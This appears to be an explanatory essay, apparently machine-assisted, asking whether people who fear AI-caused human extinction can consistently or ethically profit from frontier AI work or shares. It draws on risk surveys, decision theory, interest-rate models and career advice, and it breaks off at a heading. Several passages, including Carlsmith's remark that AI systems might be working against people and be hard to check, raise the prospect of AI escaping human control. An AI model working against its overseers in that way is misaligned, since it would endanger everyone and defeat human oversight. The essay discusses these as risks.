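# Can someone who believes AI could cause human extinction rationally profit from building it?

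## People who fear AI and earn money from it

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025, after almost seven years at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he joined Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, to help design the model's character and values. When he announced the move, he gave AI a double-digit probability of destroying the whole future of the human species. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing, or playing a large part in, human extinction or a complete loss of human power. He took the job because he judged that it might be the best way for him to help. He planned, for the time being, to accept shares in the company as part of his pay, and he already owned shares in other companies whose success depends on AI.

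Carlsmith is unusual mainly in having written all this down. Many people who work for leading AI companies, or own part of them, believe that AI could kill everyone. People in and around the industry disagree about whether such work or investment is defensible. Some think it plainly contradicts the belief, while others see no more contradiction than in a bomb-disposal officer drawing a salary. Who is right depends on exactly what the person believes and does, and on what one means by "rational".

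A frontier AI company develops the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A person's extinction risk here means the probability they give to AI killing all humans. Many survey questions and public statements also cover a permanent loss of human control over the future, which people might survive, so a figure for both outcomes together is not an estimate of extinction alone.

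### How common the belief is

The best-known evidence is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They ask researchers who publish at leading AI venues for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 they surveyed 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave a probability of at least 10%, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

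AI researchers disagree so widely about existential risk from AI that no single figure summarizes their views well. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the answers of AI models with those that 1,321 researchers had given to the same question in 2023. The researchers' median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

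The apparent doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 may be partly real, but some of it could come from the question's wording. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that Grace and her colleagues randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question, and that the 2023 median was already either 5% or 10% depending on the version.

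Only 15% of the people the team contacted in 2023 took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts answers this concern fairly well by pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. Still, AI Impacts treats the numbers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

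*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and forecasters who answer repeated surveys. In May and June 2026, the panel considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The same experts would presumably give extinction a lower probability, since it would require far more deaths. In another recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

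Surveys made up mostly of academics cannot settle what people inside the companies believe, so the evidence has to come from what employees say in public. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. In September 2026 he wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Hubinger's claim is stronger than an answer of 10% to the survey question because it covers only extinction and has a deadline.

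Other companies employ people with similar views. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, lists higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not agree to slow down.

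People who speak up are probably more worried than those who keep quiet, so none of these figures represents a typical employee. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, is broader evidence of concern. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They warn of a real risk that AI capabilities will advance beyond human understanding and control, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the technology. The statement gives no probability and does not mention extinction.

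Alexander argues that these fears are sincere, though some commentators suspect salesmanship, which would remove the puzzle. Researchers without company ties are just as concerned, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Beliefs held that long can still become convenient, but they are hard to explain as marketing. Some employees have also given up a great deal by resigning over the risk. The puzzle remains even if the believers overestimate the danger, because we can still ask whether someone who sincerely gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone should take money for building it.

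### The ways of profiting

From the most involved to the least, a person can profit from frontier AI through:

1. A capabilities job, meaning work that makes AI models more powerful or brings them sooner. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's remark, had spent three years on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.
2. A safety job, meaning work that aims to make AI models less likely to cause catastrophe. Hubinger's is one. The company pays for it out of the same funds.
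3. Equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. It often makes up a large part of an AI employee's pay, in safety and capabilities jobs alike, and at Anthropic the company adds to some of the equity that employees give to charity.
4. A stake in a private funding round, in which an investor hands money directly to a company whose shares the public cannot yet buy.
5. Publicly traded shares, which anyone with a brokerage account can buy, usually from another investor and not from the company.
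6. An index fund or pension, which holds small pieces of a great many companies. The saver may have no idea which.

The order here reflects how involved people are in building AI, which does not always match how much they earn from it. A safety researcher who joined early may hold far more equity than a capabilities researcher who joined last year, and a rich outside investor may gain more than either.

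Firm figures on pay are scarce. One informal estimate, from an online discussion in late 2025, put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. The sums people have risked by leaving give some idea of what equity can add. Alexander writes that the way Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

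The companies' values are much better documented, at least since Anthropic went public. It priced its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). On the first day of trading, November 19, 2026, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, so a stake of one millionth was worth about $1.75 million. By the close, investors who bought at the offer price had gained 17%, and those who bought at the opening price had lost almost 13%.

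Anthropic's initial public offering and a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors, together raised about $119.5 billion before expenses. OpenAI has not yet gone public, and its latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion. Both figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Google DeepMind has no shares of its own, but it belongs to Alphabet, whose shares broad index funds have held for years.

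The puzzle extends well beyond the industry. A September 2026 poll found that a majority of Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Many of them must have retirement savings in funds that own AI companies. Their share of the profit is tiny and they mostly did not choose it, but if it is wrong for someone who fears AI to own part of Anthropic, we need to explain why these savers' case is different.

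### What "rational" can mean

The question of whether Carlsmith, or the pension saver, acts rationally can contain up to three separate questions. One is whether the belief and the conduct are consistent. Someone who warns that a bridge may fall but drives across it every morning needs a further belief to explain the driving, and may well have one, perhaps that the other road is worse.

Someone who fears that AI might kill them may still serve their own interests by working for a company that builds it. The money would be no use to them if they died, but turning down the job would barely change their chance of dying. Carlsmith thinks that even entirely selfish people would probably do better if the world delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, by at least a few years. A selfish engineer could agree and still take the job, because the engineer has no power to order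 the delay.

The moral question is whether the conduct is permissible, given what it may do to other people. A tobacco executive who knows that cigarettes kill, never smokes, and retires rich has made no logical error and has served his own interests, but most people would still say he did something wrong. Someone who gives up a fortune on principle, meanwhile, may act admirably but against their own interests. So defending AI employees against the charge of hypocrisy doesn't settle whether they should be doing the work.

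Two ideas from decision theory recur in all of these arguments. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EV(\text{act}) = \sum_i p_i \times v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ if one performs the act, and $v_i$ is how good or bad that outcome is. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $500, for example, has an expected value of $5.

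Marginal impact is the difference one person's choice makes, compared with what would have happened otherwise. If an equally good surgeon was free to operate, the one who did had almost no marginal impact on whether the patient lived, however hard the operation was. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work or supplied the same money.

Put together, these ideas change what one needs to know. Someone with an extinction risk of 10% has a view about the world as a whole. The expected value of taking a job depends on how far the risk would move:

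$$\Delta R = R(\text{take the job}) - R(\text{refuse it})$$

Suppose that $\Delta R$ is one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, that is eight expected deaths, which is a lot of harm to weigh against a salary. If the job instead lowers the risk by the same amount, it saves eight lives in expectation. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much the answer depends on $\Delta R$, which nobody can observe directly. For many jobs, people disagree about whether it is positive or negative.

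Some people would say this sum leaves out what matters most. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, while deontologists hold that duties can make an act wrong even when it makes nothing worse. Suppose a getaway driver knows that an equally skilled driver is waiting to replace him. Judged by outcomes, his driving adds little or no harm, but a deontologist would say he should not drive for robbers at all. Either approach can support joining an AI company or staying out. A consequentialist who thinks one more researcher speeds up a dangerous race will refuse the job, and someone who believes in a duty to rescue may feel bound to take it.

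People who share the fear have defended three broad positions. Some say a worried person should work inside a frontier AI company to make its models safer or influence its decisions, since the company will keep building them anyway. Others would invest in AI and give the gains away, arguing that somebody will collect the profits and that the money could pay for reducing the risk. A third group abstains because they think nobody should help build, or profit from, something they believe may kill everyone.

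## Whether the belief and the profit are consistent

Many critics of the AI industry think its warnings of extinction are insincere, because nobody who believed AI might kill everyone would get rich by building it. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this charge. In one, the warnings are advertising, since an AI capable of wiping out humanity must also be capable of doing a company's paperwork. In another, talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies frighten governments into rules that shut out everyone except a few large, well-connected firms. The conservative commentator Mollie Hemingway made that accusation in September 2026, saying the aim was to "keep anybody else out for decades to come", as LaChance (2026) reports in *Mollie Hemingway*.

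Alexander answers that outside experts share the fear and that the leaders voiced it before their companies existed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Bengio turned to activism the same year. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Amodei, one of the leaders, was an ordinary employee at OpenAI in 2017 when he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

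This is a good answer to the claim that companies made up the danger to sell their products. It doesn't explain why people who believe in the danger build AI anyway. Amodei feared a race in 2017, and in 2021 he helped found another company competing in it. He may think a careful competitor makes the race safer, but his early warnings aren't evidence that he is right. People who risked their equity by leaving, such as Coxon and Kokotajlo, clearly meant what they said, which is awkward for colleagues who share the fear and stay. Those colleagues presumably disagree about what resigning would achieve.

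A company can also believe its own warnings and do little about them. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign at that point that Anthropic was holding back its models. Alexander's evidence is about what people believe, so it doesn't rebut Legum's criticism of the company's actions. Still, weak action is poor evidence of insincerity, because even frightened leaders have a reason to keep going if they fear that a less careful rival would overtake them.

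The critic Dave Karpf accepts that the insiders believe what they say. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that their sincerity gives nobody else a reason to believe them, and notes that nearly all of the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a subculture with a long-standing interest in the subject. He is right that sincerity doesn't make a belief true, but a single subculture can hardly explain the answers of more than a thousand researchers, most of them academics. Looking for hidden motives doesn't help much either, since the critics may have them too. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated are promoting the claim that the warnings are a "psyop".

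Someone can fear AI and work on it without contradiction unless they also believe, for instance, that taking the job raises the risk and that no salary could justify raising it. Some believers deny that the job raises the risk, because they think their work makes AI safer or that the company would otherwise hire someone just as good. Others might accept that it raises the risk slightly but want the money more, which would also be consistent, though few people would admire it.

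### Money that only survivors can spend

Someone who expects AI to kill them may still have reason to want shares that pay off years from now, even if they care only about themself. Money is useless to them after extinction, so they should judge an investment by how it does in the futures where they survive.

Suppose an investor can choose between AI shares and an ordinary fund, and there is a 50% chance of an AI boom. If there is a boom, the chance of extinction is 40%. Without one, it is zero, so the overall risk is 20%. AI shares triple in value in a boom and lose half their value otherwise, while the ordinary fund returns 1.5 times the money invested either way.

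| Future | Probability | AI shares | Ordinary fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, people survive | 30% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Boom, then extinction | 20% | 3, but nobody can spend it | 1.5, but nobody can spend it |
| No boom | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An investor who ignores extinction expects AI shares to return

$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.75$$

and prefers them to the fund. An investor who counts only the surviving futures is left with 80% of the probability, of which the boom makes up 30 points:

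$$P(\text{boom} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{0.30}{0.80} = 0.375$$

$$0.375 \times 3 + 0.625 \times 0.5 \approx 1.44$$

The fund is now the better choice. Both investors agree about how likely a boom is and how much the shares would gain from it, but the second also takes into account that he or she would be dead in many of the futures in which the shares do well.

How much this matters depends on how likely a boom is to lead to extinction. In this example, the two investments are equally good when extinction follows a third of booms, an overall risk of about 17%. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10%, a common answer among AI researchers, would expect about 1.61 from AI shares and should still buy them. If extinction were just as likely without a boom, it wouldn't affect the choice, because it would remove good and bad years for the shares in equal proportion.

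The timing of the catastrophe also matters. If the shares triple several years before it, the investor can sell them and enjoy the money. Suppose a dollar spent in those years gives the investor some fraction of the benefit it would give a person with a normal life ahead. On these numbers, AI shares beat the fund if that fraction exceeds one sixth, and if it reaches one, the expected return is again 1.75. An AI employee's salary is easy to spend before the catastrophe, but equity they cannot sell for years is closer to the original example.

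The example also assumes that a dollar is equally useful in every future where humanity survives, which is unlikely. An extra dollar is worth less to the investor if a boom makes everyone rich, but more if the boom takes away the investor's job, in which case AI shares become a kind of insurance. The shares beat the fund again once a dollar in a survivable boom is worth only about 11% more to the investor than a dollar without a boom.

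### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this insurance. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline and the tests, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper.

In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it. The household therefore consumes 25% less, while the owners of private AI companies take the gains. Ordinary investors cannot buy stakes in those companies, so they bid up publicly traded AI shares as a partial substitute. The household dislikes losses so strongly that, after such a leap, it values an extra dollar about three times as much as before, far more than the 11% increase that would tip the choice between the two investments.

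Chen calculates that if the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If a fifth of the leaps kill everyone, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. Extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance because nobody would be left to collect, but relative to dividends they still cost 1.7 times as much as other shares, down from twice as much.

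These results come from a simple model with assumed numbers, and Chen acknowledges in the preface that a later result in the paper, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as stated. The extinction result is more secure because it follows from the same reasoning as the two-investment example. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so ordinary investors can buy a kind of stake that is unavailable to them in the model.

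Owning AI shares as insurance suits some people much better than others. A translator who expects AI to take over translation has a selfish reason to own them, even while fearing extinction. A researcher at Anthropic already has pay and equity that depend on the company's success, so buying more AI shares would mostly add to that bet. Investors who bid up the shares today also leave less room for them to rise. A separate argument, known as mission hedging, applies to people who want money in dangerous futures so they can give it away.

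### Extinction risk as a discount rate

So far the catastrophe has been a single event. If it could come in any year, the risk grows with the length of the wait. Let $m$ be the probability of extinction in a given year. A purely selfish person should multiply the value of money due in $t$ years by their chance of being there to receive it:

$$\text{weight} = (1-m)^t$$

This works like an extra discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future money compared with money today. Someone who would otherwise lend at a real interest rate (one adjusted for inflation) of $r_0$ now needs a rate $r$ that makes up for the futures in which they never collect:

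$$(1-m)(1+r) = 1+r_0, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx r_0 + m$$

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes to a little over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If that yearly risk continued, the risk alone would reduce the value of a dollar due in 30 years to 73 cents. That is a reason to save somewhat less, prefer cash to distant equity, and take an expensive holiday sooner, but not to empty a pension. Williams's reported estimate of 70% within three years, which assumes that neither governments nor companies act, comes to about 33% a year. If that continued, a dollar due in ten years would be worth less than two cents, and saving for old age would make almost no sense.

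Borrowing heavily would be rash for most people who believe AI could cause human extinction. They would have to repay the debt if they survived, and with a yearly risk of 1% they would almost certainly survive the next few years. An AI researcher with a mortgage and a retirement account may therefore sincerely believe that the risk of extinction is 10%.

There is also an argument for saving more. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca assumes that AI will take over human labour and that each household's share of the AI labour will depend on its existing wealth. People then have a selfish reason to build up wealth before the change. In his model, this competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. A believer who finds this outcome more likely than extinction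 should spend less and buy assets.

### What interest rates reveal about investors

If many investors feared extinction, their reluctance to save should affect interest rates across the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise whether people expect AI to kill everyone or to make everyone rich. People who expect to die have little reason to save, and people who expect to be rich don't need to. Lenders become scarce in both cases, so borrowers must pay more. A standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule, puts the two effects side by side:

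$$r \approx \rho + m + \theta g$$

Here $\rho$ is ordinary impatience, $m$ is the yearly probability of death, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Chow and colleagues define successful transformative AI as technology that pushes world economic growth above 30% a year. With $\theta$ equal to one, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add 28 percentage points to the interest rate, while a 1% yearly extinction risk would add only one point.

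Their evidence mostly concerns growth. They found that faster growth tended to follow higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The link was similar when they calculated real rates from forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries. The observations overlap and come from only a few decades, so the bond comparison is suggestive at best. For extinction, they rely on theory and on earlier research connecting mortality with saving. They also explain that share prices are a worse guide than interest rates because hopes of growth may raise share prices while fear of extinction lowers them.

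In the online essay that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Rates have climbed since then. The US government's 30-year real yield averaged 2.66% in April 2026, up from 2.58% in December (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). On August 20, 30-year inflation-linked bonds sold at auction with a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years (TipsWatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

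AI may have contributed to the rise in yields, but there are plainer explanations. TipsWatch attributes it to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Inflation can't explain all of it, since *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields between late February and September was in the real rate. Borrowing is a better explanation, and some of it pays for AI. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, Halperin cited a Meta bond of about $27 billion and said that AI companies' demand for capital was probably already raising rates. That demand can raise rates even if no lender expects extinction.

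Halperin called the 30-year real yield that day, 2.75%, high but within historical norms, and far below what he would expect if investors shared the beliefs common in San Francisco. The latest yields are only slightly higher, so they are still evidence against the claim that investors are confident of 30% growth in the near future. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors fear extinction. Halperin said that even a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates. A 10% risk of extinction over a decade would add only one percentage point to rates, which would be just as hard to detect.

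Some economists doubt that rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a newer model by Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth jumps from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The model drops the assumption that everyone shares equally in the growth. The blog's earlier post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth brought a treatment for ageing that no one can buy today, for example, people might save more to afford it.

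The most direct evidence is also hard to reconcile with the original prediction that yields should rise if faster AI progress means more growth or more danger. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) stud
ied US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected human-level AI sooner.

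In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average AI release would have cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy without scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange if news of faster AI progress reassured investors about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. For example, AI gains may go to wealthy people who put much of their new money into safe bonds, or a richer economy may make government debt safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

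Interest rates are therefore a poor guide to whether other investors fear extinction. But a selfish believer doesn't need to know what other investors fear. If the believer expects a 1% chance of dying each year, they should discount future money accordingly, whatever the bond market does.

### Where self-interest and morality part

Nothing so far has counted what the job or the shares do to other people. Suppose that taking a job adds one in a million to extinction risk. Economists value small risks of death by what people will pay to avoid them, and a common figure in the United States is around $10 million per life. The worker's own expected loss is

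$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$10$$

while the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000$$

A sensible selfish person would not turn down a salary of several hundred thousand dollars to avoid a loss worth $10. Valued at the same rate, the harm to everyone comes to $80 billion, but the worker bears only a tiny part of it and keeps the whole salary.

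Even slight concern for strangers can outweigh the worker's financial gain. A mid-level offer at Anthropic is worth $550,000 by an informal estimate. If the worker cares about each stranger only one 145,000th as much as about themself, the expected harm to strangers would cancel out the entire salary. In practice, even less concern would be enough, because the worker would give up only the difference between that salary and what they could earn elsewhere.

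One in a million is an assumption, and some jobs may raise the risk by far less or even reduce it. The same gap between the effect on everyone and the effect on oneself appears when the work reduces risk. A safety researcher who lowers extinction risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, but self-interest alone would justify paying only $10 to do so. Anyone defending a capabilities job may also count the good that AI could do for billions of people, but they must then count the danger to everyone as well, not only their own share of it.

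A person can sincerely fear that AI could cause human extinction and still profit from building it without contradiction. Doing so can serve their own interests and still be wrong. If they say they took the job to make extinction less likely, they need reasons to think their work will do that.

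## The case for working inside an AI company

Carlsmith (2025) gives one of the fullest defences of taking such a job in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He starts with what a frontier AI company can do better than anyone outside it. It can study its own most capable models, publish what it learns about making them safe, and show governments and the public examples of dangerous behaviour. It can also set a standard for other companies and support regulation, or even a pause. Once AI can do safety research, the company could use a great deal of AI for that work. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, but he is wary of any plan that relies on the company doing them at great cost to its business.

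Anthropic also intensifies competition, may bring dangerous AI sooner, and could release a system that nobody can control. Carlsmith thinks the good it does outweighs these harms, though he is less confident than he would like. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison is tricky, because it depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If its safety researchers were spread across governments, universities and other companies, the world without Anthropic might look much better.

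Carlsmith would not refuse the job merely because the company did more harm than good. Someone who joins an organisation usually helps it do more of what it already does, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But a particular job can reduce the harm. Suppose a company adds 1 percentage point to extinction risk, and would add 1.1 points without its safety team. The team lowers the risk by 0.1 points even though the company as a whole raises it. He knows safety-minded people at institutions he thinks worse than Anthropic, and believes that their working there has good effects and is morally right.

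This general argument may apply less well to his own job than to some others. He went to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He acknowledges that it is easy to write an instruction not to kill everyone and much harder to build an AI that reliably follows instructions, so better instructions might do little to reduce the risk of extinction. He thought the work was worth trying anyway, partly because he had spent years writing about AI companies from a distance and expected to learn a lot inside one.

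Some people who want governments to restrain AI development think they should push for this from outside the companies, because they expect the companies to resist. Carlsmith answers that a pause only gives people time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. That seems right. He adds that companies can promote restraint from within by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation, but this is in tension with his own warning against relying on Anthropic to make large sacrifices.

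### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith doesn't think that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have AI solve the problem. Relying on AI would mean trusting systems that people barely understand and that might be working against them. People would also struggle to check the AI's work. Researchers would have to make rapid progress under commercial pressure, and they couldn't learn from the failures that matter most, because those could kill everyone.

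He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose this risk on every living human, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify it. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else will do so anyway, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid all companies, including Anthropic, from trying.

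Ten months later Hubinger, one of Anthropic's most senior safety researchers, said something similar. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

None of this refutes Carlsmith's case for taking the job, but it makes the case for Anthropic itself depend heavily on what its rivals would do. If they would stop when Anthropic stopped, Anthropic would have no good reason to continue. A safety researcher would still have a reason to work there as long as the company kept going.

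### Different jobs at the same company

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers. Its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) sorts the jobs by what they mainly achieve. It recommends technical safety research, some policy and governance work, designing the company's rules for releasing models, and information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying a model. People in these jobs can reduce the risk even if the company as a whole increases it, and they have access to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would outside.

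Most other jobs mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI sooner. 80,000 Hours includes in this group research on more powerful models, as well as sales, marketing, fundraising, human resources and operations. By that standard, even a recruiter may be doing capabilities work. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid all these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about the company being a force for good.

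Safety work can speed up AI too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and probably drew more effort into the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much safety research still lowers the risk overall. It also guessed in 2024 that work on a model after its initial training was less likely to hasten dangerous AI. That second guess is much less plausible now, because companies get much of their models' reasoning ability from this stage.

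80,000 Hours has become more cautious over time. In the 2023 version, it described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety" and listed the chance to shape a company's approach among the main attractions of working there. It thought advancing capabilities was probably harmful in general, but that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It warned mainly about work that makes large models more efficient to train, and about marketing, commercialisation and fundraising.

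80,000 Hours rewrote its review in 2024 because events over the preceding year had made it more worried (Koehler 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*). OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the board was replaced. Several senior safety staff had resigned, reportedly because the company had not given them the computing power it had promised. OpenAI had also used departing employees' equity to pressure them into agreeing not to criticise it. In the new version, 80,000 Hours advised readers against the vast majority of jobs outside safety, and said that wanting to influence the company's culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

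That is still largely the current advice on whether to join. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a newer page for people already inside, says they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its three examples from OpenAI suggest that an insider with influence may do best to use it elsewhere. One is about current employees who raised concerns, but the other two are Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, who both left. Leung went on to become chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.

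80,000 Hours has ties to the industry, which it discloses. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Capabilities jobs taken for another reason

People who fear AI take capabilities jobs for several reasons, and each reason needs something different to be true.

| Job | When it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Safety job | The work makes AI safer by more than it helps the company build faster |
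| Capabilities job, for influence | The worker improves the company's decisions by enough to outweigh the work itself |
| Capabilities job, for skills | The worker later moves to safety work and is much better at it as a result |
| Capabilities job, for money | The worker's donations reduce the risk by more than the work adds to it |
| Capabilities job, to help a careful company | The company's success makes AI safer than its rivals' success would |

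Carlsmith's claim that a good job can exist inside a harmful company mostly supports the top row. He grants that safety-minded people have sometimes been too concerned about speeding up AI, but that falls far short of recommending a career in it.

For the other jobs, the best collection of views is 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which predates the 2023 review. It asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take roles that also advance capabilities, and 11 answered. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew to disagree with each other, so the number on each side is weak evidence of how common each view is. Readers also can't tell which respondents worked for AI companies.

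The most opposed expert thought that capabilities work hastens the destruction of everything, and that any insight or influence gained inside a company is trivial by comparison. This expert imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, but 10 years once researchers have AGI to study. If humanity survives only 5 years after AGI arrives, researchers can do half the work in that time. The other half takes 10 years without AGI, so they need to start at least 10 years before it arrives, and anyone who brings AGI closer leaves them less time.

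Another expert said that nobody had a plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, and that publishing capabilities advances was unacceptable on any moral view. This expert thought it acceptable to work in AI at a company that keeps its research private and stays away from the frontier. A third said it was extremely irresponsible to speed up even the companies that seem friendliest to safety.

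Several experts thought it acceptable, under some conditions, to take a job advancing AI capabilities. One favoured taking such a job to learn, provided that the person stays friends with people who worry about AI and keeps reading about the risks. The same expert supported taking a job to lobby for safety only if it was very senior, which excludes most people who might consider it. Another thought that a junior employee's new skills would probably do more good than their small contribution would do harm, but advised against raising money or generating publicity for a company unless the employee really supported it.

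One of the more favourable experts pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by about 1/6,000. A safety-minded person's influence on colleagues could easily matter more. But this comparison makes a capabilities job look less harmful than it is, because most of those authors were not training frontier models, and the expert who condemned helping friendly companies thought that a few top researchers account for much of the progress.

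The expert who gave the most favourable answer thought that capabilities work at a large company was probably good on balance if it built trust between the few companies likely to develop the most powerful AI. A 1% reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it would be enough, but a 0.1% reduction might not be. The expert also thought that a worker with an idea that could bring AGI six months closer should probably not tell their employer. Hardly anyone doing an ordinary capabilities job could show that they met these conditions.

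### The careful company in the lead

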